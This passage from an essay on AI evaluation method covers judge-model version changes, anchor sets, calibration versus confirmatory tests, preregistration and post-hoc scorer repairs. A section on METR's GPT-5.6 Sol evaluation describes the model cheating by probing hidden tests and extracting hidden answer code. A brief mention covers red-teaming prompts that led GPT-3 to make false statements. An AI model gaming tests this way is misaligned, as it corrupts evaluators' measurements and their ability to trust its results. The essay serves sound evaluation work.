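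Anchors can also misstate how much scores shift between engines. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 harsher on ordinary proposals, and the 0.11 could be chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. Anchors should therefore include plenty of ordinary records as well as clear successes and failures. Zhang and Yang set their decision thresholds after seeing much of the data, and the thresholds have been tested on only two later pairs of judges.

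### Averaging leaves the bias in place

Scoring each record several times and taking the average makes an engine more consistent, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ENEM essays 189 points too low on average, and its typical error was 243 points with three scores per essay. Repeated scores from the panel's judges had an average variance of 1,877. If that figure applies to Sonnet 4.6, its squared error is approximately

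243² = 189² + 1,877/3 + 151².

The first term on the right is its average harshness, the second is random variation between repeats, and the last is its remaining disagreement with the human scores on particular essays. Unlimited repeats would remove only the second term, reducing the error from 243 points to about 242. Removing the average harshness would reduce the error to about 153.

A majority vote on pass-or-fail verdicts can make an error more likely. If a judge wrongly passes a certain run 60% of the time, the majority of five independent calls will wrongly pass it 68% of the time.

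### A release procedure

An evaluator should treat a new judge version as a new engine, even if the provider calls it an improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, the only reliable gain in accuracy was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

Before using a changed engine, the evaluator can work through these steps:

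1. Record the versions of the judge, serving software, prompt template, parser, libraries and test environment, and save the judge's raw replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also recommends recording numerical precision and the order of requests.
2. Before the first comparison, write down what result would make the new engine acceptable, as Jarmak advises.
3. Score the anchor set with the old and new engines, repeating each at least three times if its verdicts vary.
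4. Compare the two engines' verdicts record by record.
5. Estimate the new engine's sensitivity and specificity on held-out records.
6. Rescore earlier runs with the new engine before comparing them with new results.

Comparing verdicts record by record can reveal a change that is unclear from the totals. Suppose an update lowers the invented engine's specificity on its 120 labelled failures from 0.70 to 0.60. The engine now fails 72 of them instead of 84, because 18 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 6 changed from pass to fail. Comparing the two rates as if they came from separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10. But both versions scored the same records, and 96 verdicts didn't change. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time.

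The update also makes old and new results incomparable. Suppose last year's model and this year's both succeed on 50% of tasks, and the engine's sensitivity is still 0.90. The old engine passed 60% of last year's runs, and the updated one passes 65% of this year's, so the new model appears five points better. Rescoring last year's records with the updated engine also gives 65%, provided the engine's error rates are the same for both models.

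Scoring the new runs with the old engine would also make the results comparable, but that engine may no longer be available. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison because the platform retired an older Gemini Pro version during the study. Evaluators should save the old engine's anchor verdicts and run both versions while both are available.

For engines that execute code, Jarmak recommends rerunning part of the old baseline in the current environment. If work that used to pass now fails, the release should wait until someone finds out why.

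### When an anchor set stops being independent

Using an anchor set only to detect changes does little to weaken it as a test, but using it to repair the engine turns it into a tuning set. If the evaluator rewrites the updated engine's prompt until specificity on the same 120 records returns to 0.70, specificity on other failures might still be 0.62.

After several such repairs, the prompt may contain many instructions aimed at particular anchor records. A later update could then make the engine worse on ordinary runs without changing its anchor verdicts, so the anchor set becomes less useful even for detecting that something has gone wrong.

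It is safer to add a second anchor set, which someone outside the team keeps for checking finished engines, as with held-out labels. If the team studies errors in the second set, those records move to the first and new labelled records replace them. Jarmak suggests an overlap period when a test set changes. Scoring the old and new sets with the same engine shows how much of any difference comes from the records.

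## How does a confirmatory test differ from calibration?

During calibration, a bad result shows the evaluator which part of the scorer to repair before trying again. A confirmatory test doesn't allow repairs and retries. The evaluator states a claim, commits to a method, collects data that influenced neither, and reports whether the claim held up.

People often treat two confirmatory questions as one: whether the frozen engine meets a stated accuracy on held-out records, and whether a claim about a new model holds on new runs.

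| | Calibration | Test of the engine | Test of a claim about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the engine and estimate its errors | Find out whether the frozen engine meets a stated accuracy | Find out whether the claim is true of the new model |
| Permitted changes | Any part of the engine, with a log of versions | None | None to the claim, engine or analysis, unless the evaluator documents and explains them |
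| Data | Labelled old records | Labelled records that nobody used for tuning | New runs, with human labels on a random sample |
| Conclusion | An engine to freeze, with estimated error rates | The engine does or doesn't meet the requirement on records like these | The new runs do or don't establish the claim |

An engine can pass its own test without showing that the claim about the model is true. The invented engine has a specificity of 0.70, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.77, so it would meet a requirement of 0.60, but meeting it doesn't show how often the next model succeeds. The engine would fail a requirement of 0.70, but the evaluator could still test a claim about a model by having people label enough of that model's runs.

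### Can data used to build something also support it?

Evaluators usually assume that the records used to tune a scorer can't also count as evidence for it. Philosophers of science have argued about this principle for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it.

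A stricter version requires *use-novelty*. As *Novel Evidence and Severe Tests* (2022) summarises it, evidence genuinely tests a hypothesis only if nobody used that evidence to construct the hypothesis. The evidence can still be old. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, but the orbit strongly supports general relativity because he didn't adjust the theory to fit it. A creationist who says that God placed each fossil where we find it also accounts for old facts, but those facts don't test the explanation because they were used to construct it.

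Last year's records can serve as a confirmatory test if the scorer's developers didn't use or read them before finishing its prompt. This year's runs must meet the same condition.

The philosopher John Worrall, the best-known defender of use-novelty, allows data to be used twice in some cases. In *Error, tests and theory confirmation* (2010), he accepts that data used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework can strongly support that theory, but can't support the framework. Suppose an evaluator has chosen a judge that gives scores from 0 to 100, and a pass mark of 70 fits the labelled records best. On Worrall's view, the records support 70 over other pass marks for this judge, but they don't support the decision to use this kind of judge.

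Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that the same data can sometimes be used both to calibrate a model and to confirm it. In one of their examples, Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures both to narrow down how much aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the climate and to conclude that the models with both influences were better.

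Steele and Werndl defend this with Bayesian probability. If *M* is a general model, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are its specific versions, and *E* is the evidence, then

Pr(*E* | *M*) = Pr(*E* | *M*₁) × Pr(*M*₁ | *M*) + Pr(*E* | *M*₂) × Pr(*M*₂ | *M*) + …

This is an average over all the versions, weighted by how plausible each one was before the evidence came in. The evidence supports one general model over another if the first model's average is higher. This can happen because its versions generally fit better, or because the versions that fit well were more plausible to begin with.

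The averaging matters for a scoring engine. Suppose design A has 20 equally plausible prompts and design B has one. If a prompt is the right one, it should match the human label on each record with 80% probability, independently of the other records. Each extra match then makes the observed labels 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable under that prompt. On 100 records, A's best prompt matches 87 labels, its other 19 prompts match 80 each, and B's prompt matches 85.

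A's best prompt has two more matches than B's, so the labels are 4² = 16 times as probable under A's best prompt as under B's. But A has 20 prompts, and the other 19 add almost nothing to the average, so the labels' average probability under A is only about 16/20 = 0.8 times their probability under B. A Bayesian who uses the same records both to choose a prompt and to compare the designs would therefore slightly prefer B.

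So an evaluator can't use this argument to report 87% as the winning prompt's accuracy. The argument also requires a full list of the prompts and a judgment of how plausible each was before anyone read the records. An evaluator who read five misjudged runs and wrote a rule about a phrase the runs shared has neither.

Steele and Werndl warn about this problem too. They imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and some hair at a crime scene and names a rich visitor as the likely murderer. The detective can't then cite the earring and hair as further evidence against her, because they are the reason for suspecting her. In the same way, an evaluator's confidence in the new rule already reflects the five runs that prompted it.

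Another approach is to consider how hard the test was to pass. Mayo (2014) describes the disputed pattern as using data to construct a hypothesis that fits them, then using the same data as evidence for it. *Novel Evidence and Severe Tests* argues that people value novelty because they really want *severe* tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail.

Editing a prompt until 95% of its verdicts match the labels isn't a severe test, because a determined evaluator would probably reach 95% even with a poor engine. Estimating specificity from 120 held-out failures also uses data to construct a hypothesis, in this case that the true specificity is between 0.61 and 0.77. But this method produces an interval that contains the true value about 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Severity explains why only the second practice is sound, which a simple ban on using the same data to construct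 and test a hypothesis can't do.

Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* likewise calls the usual intuitions about use-novelty too crude. Their earlier paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), found that classical hypothesis testing can use the same data to calibrate and confirm a model, while cross-validation partly supports the case for using separate data for each.

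All these positions imply that an evaluator who tunes a prompt by hand should test it on records that nobody has used. They differ more when a program searches a fixed list of settings. A Bayesian analysis could then use every label for both calibration and testing, which would help when labels are scarce, but its result would depend on how plausible each setting was assumed to be.

Separate test data is useful only if past cases are a guide to new ones. Steele and Werndl point out that if the future climate is independent of the past, past temperatures give no reason to prefer one forecast over another, even if they are split into two sets. Similarly, held-out records from old models can't show how accurate the scorer will be when a new model fails in unfamiliar ways.

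### A plan for the running example

Evaluators can make a confirmatory test credible by preregistering a plan for it. Suppose the claim is that a new model succeeds on more than 40% of a certain kind of task. The plan could say:

| Item | Registered decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is above 40% |
| Frozen engine | The exact judge, prompt, parser, tests, threshold and code, with the error rates measured on held-out records |
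| Runs | One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks that nobody used for tuning, with the same tools and time limit |
| Sample size | 1,000 runs and 200 human labels, with no additions after anyone sees a result |
| Primary measure | The success rate estimated by PPI++ from the human labels and the engine's verdicts |
| Invalid runs | Repeat a run once if the test environment crashes. Count it as a failure if the environment crashes again |
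| Label audit | Two reviewers label 200 randomly chosen runs without seeing the model's name or the verdict, and a third settles disagreements. Undecided runs count as failures |
| Decision rule | The data establish the claim if the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is above 40% |

The plan needs this much detail because small choices can decide the result. Suppose the engine passes 600 of the 1,000 runs. The raw score of 60%, with an interval from 57% to 63%, would appear to establish the claim. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 50%, with an interval that starts at 39.9%, which is too low to establish the claim. A one-sided 95% limit, also a reasonable choice for this kind of claim, would be about 41.5%, which is high enough. An evaluator who chose between the two after seeing the numbers could reach either conclusion.

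The choice of primary measure also affects the chance of a clear answer. If the true rate is 50% and the old error rates still apply, the old correction would put the lower limit above 40% only about half the time. PPI++ with 200 labels from the new runs would do so about 92% of the time. If reviewers found 104 successes in the audit, as in the earlier example, the estimate would be about 51%, with an interval from 45% to 57%, so the same 600 passes would support the claim.

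The evaluator has to choose PPI++ before seeing the 39.9%, though. If they order the audit only because the old correction fell short, they are testing the claim twice. If the true rate were exactly 40%, each method would wrongly support the claim about 2.5% of the time, so at least one of them could do so up to 5% of the time.

The rule for invalid runs can matter just as much. If 60 of 1,000 runs crash and the model succeeds on 440, its success rate is 44% when crashes count as failures and 46.8% when they are excluded. With a margin of about six points, the interval lies entirely above 40% only if the evaluator excludes the crashes.

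If the lower limit is below 40%, the evaluator should report that the data don't establish the claim. The claim could still be true. If the true rate were 45%, this plan would establish the claim only about 39% of the time. To conclude that the rate is below 40%, the evaluator would need an upper limit below 40%.

### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a general protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations. It has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, writing a project plan, collecting data, analysing the data, and drawing conclusions. The evaluator registers the first three phases in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, and later adds a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The registration can be private or public, and evaluators with sensitive material can limit access to a review board or another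 trusted party.

The protocol separates the purpose of an evaluation from its technical objective. The purpose might be to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and the objective to estimate a particular error rate to a stated precision. The protocol also allows small pilot tests after registration if the evaluator documents any resulting changes. For a scoring engine, pilot runs should stay out of the final sample because they may have influenced the rules.

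Registration doesn't prove that the plan came before the results, because an evaluator with access to the model could run the evaluation privately and then register a plan that fits. Carro and colleagues argue that outside feedback discourages this, because if a reviewer asks for even a minor change to the plan, the finished results become harder to use.

Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. The studies came before the protocol, so they show how it would organise an evaluation, not whether it makes results more reliable. In one of them, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained a program to write prompts that lead GPT-3 to make false statements. Carro and colleagues describe the target as raising the share of false statements from 30% to above 70%. The share reached 74% by human judgment, and they record the target as achieved.

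A preregistered decision rule would probably have led to a more cautious conclusion. The study tested 100 generated prompts, and if these count as 100 independent trials, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 82%. Because that interval includes 70%, the data don't establish a rate above 70%, although they clearly show an increase from 30%. Carro and colleagues also note that such a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty.

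The same study shows why the plan should include human labels. Casper and colleagues repeated the process with a classifier trained on labels from ChatGPT. This classifier marked 76% of the resulting statements as false, but the researchers read them and found no apparent tendency towards falsehood. Many were toxic or nonsense that resembled code. An evaluator who had registered only the classifier's score would have reported a success.

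Some AI evaluators already use preregistration. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it does so to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality, according to Carro and colleagues. Sunkavalli amended the plan for the 2026 audit of essay judges once, downgrading one hypothesis from confirmatory to descriptive. This happened after an independent review of the design but before any confirmatory result was calculated. A change at that stage does little harm, because nobody can yet know which version of the plan would produce more favourable results.

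### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one scoring rule can matter. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It calculates a *50% time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task a model completes half the time.

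METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs:

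| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

If the claim had been that Sol's time horizon is longer than eight hours, the standard rule wouldn't establish it, because the interval starts at five hours, but leaving out the cheating would, because the interval then starts at 13 hours. The choice of rule also affects comparisons with other models. Under the standard rule, Transformer places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

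None of the three treatments reliably measures what Sol can do. If Sol cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, the standard rule understates its ability. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for tasks it may not be able to solve. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for that treatment reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on METR finding the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as success.

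METR already had a standard rule, so readers have little reason to suspect that it chose 11.3 hours because it liked the answer. But the rule didn't make the measurement reliable, and METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

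An evaluator can prepare for this by registering one treatment of cheating as primary and the others as secondary. The evaluator can also commit in the plan to withholding the claim if the treatments lead to different conclusions. This is stricter than reporting only the primary result, but it prevents a claim about ability from depending on a debatable rule about conduct.

A public plan also helps readers when the developer has some control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response. With a plan registered in advance, readers could check whether the primary analysis had changed.

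### Repairing a defect after seeing the results

Evaluators will sometimes find a scoring defect only after they have the results. Leaving a known defect in place would be wrong, but fixing it then lets them steer the result.

The evaluator should first decide whether the scorer departed from the plan or the plan was a poor choice. If the parser reads "not passed" as "passed", fixing it makes the scorer follow the plan. If the evaluator decides that cheating should now count as success, they have changed the claim being tested. They can report an analysis using the new rule as secondary, but it shouldn't replace the registered one.

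For a genuine defect, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Log the defect, who found it, when they found it and which results they had already seen.
2. Give the repair to someone who doesn't know which model produced each run or which result the repair would favour.
3. Rescore every run by every model with the repaired engine, and measure its error rates again.
4. Report the results from before and after the repair.
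5. Collect new runs if the repair changes the conclusion.

Suppose the registered analysis gives a success rate of 45% with a lower limit of 39.2%, so it does not support the claim that the rate is above 40%. The evaluator then finds that the software cut off the end of long logs, hiding the last steps from both the reviewers and the judge. Reviewers recheck every shortened log in the audit, including those they had marked as successes, and five of the 200 labels change from failure to success. After the judge rescores all the runs using the complete logs, the estimate is 47.5% and the lower limit is 41.7%.

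The repair is correct, and 47.5% is the better estimate. But the evaluator might never have looked for the defect if the first result had been 48%. People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, especially mistakes that would explain the disappointing result. An evaluator who wants a high score will investigate successes that the engine marked as failures and may never find the failures it marked as successes. Even if each repair is correct, the repairs together can push the score upwards.

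The evaluator can reduce this bias by hiding the models' names and by searching equally hard for errors in both directions. Neither step removes it completely when a single repair determines whether the claim meets the threshold, so the evaluator should freeze the repaired engine and test it on new runs. If that is impossible, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, the evaluator should report that the claim met the threshold only after a repair made with the results known.

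### Is preregistration too rigid?

AI evaluators often have little time with a model before its release, and the model may behave unexpectedly. A detailed plan could seem like a waste of effort, or even an obstacle to noticing something important.

Carro and colleagues reply that planning shifts work earlier more than it adds work. An evaluator who writes the analysis plan first may discover that 30 labels are too few while there is still time to collect more. They also say that a plan doesn't prevent exploration, since it only records which decisions came before the results. They accept departures from the plan as long as the evaluator can explain them clearly.

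If a departure from the planned analysis changes the conclusion, a confirmatory claim needs new data as well as an explanation. For example, an evaluator can give a clear and sensible reason for using a one-sided limit after seeing the results, but the original test still didn't establish the claim. A departure that leaves the conclusion unchanged needs only an explanation.

Carro and colleagues accept that their full protocol doesn't suit very short timelines, purely exploratory work, or routine evaluations with settled methods. A shorter plan can work in some of these cases. An organisation that tests every new model in the same way can register its method once, then add only the model's name and the claim each time. The eight decisions in the running example fit on one page, and writing them down would take far less time than reviewing the 200 runs.

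The plan can also include a procedure for surprises. For example, it can require the evaluator to send any behaviour that the criteria don't cover to two reviewers who don't know the model's name, and to report the result twice, once counting those runs as successes and once as failures. If the evaluator notices something else, such as unusually good performance on database tasks, they can publish it immediately as an exploratory finding and register it as a claim to test on the next set of runs.
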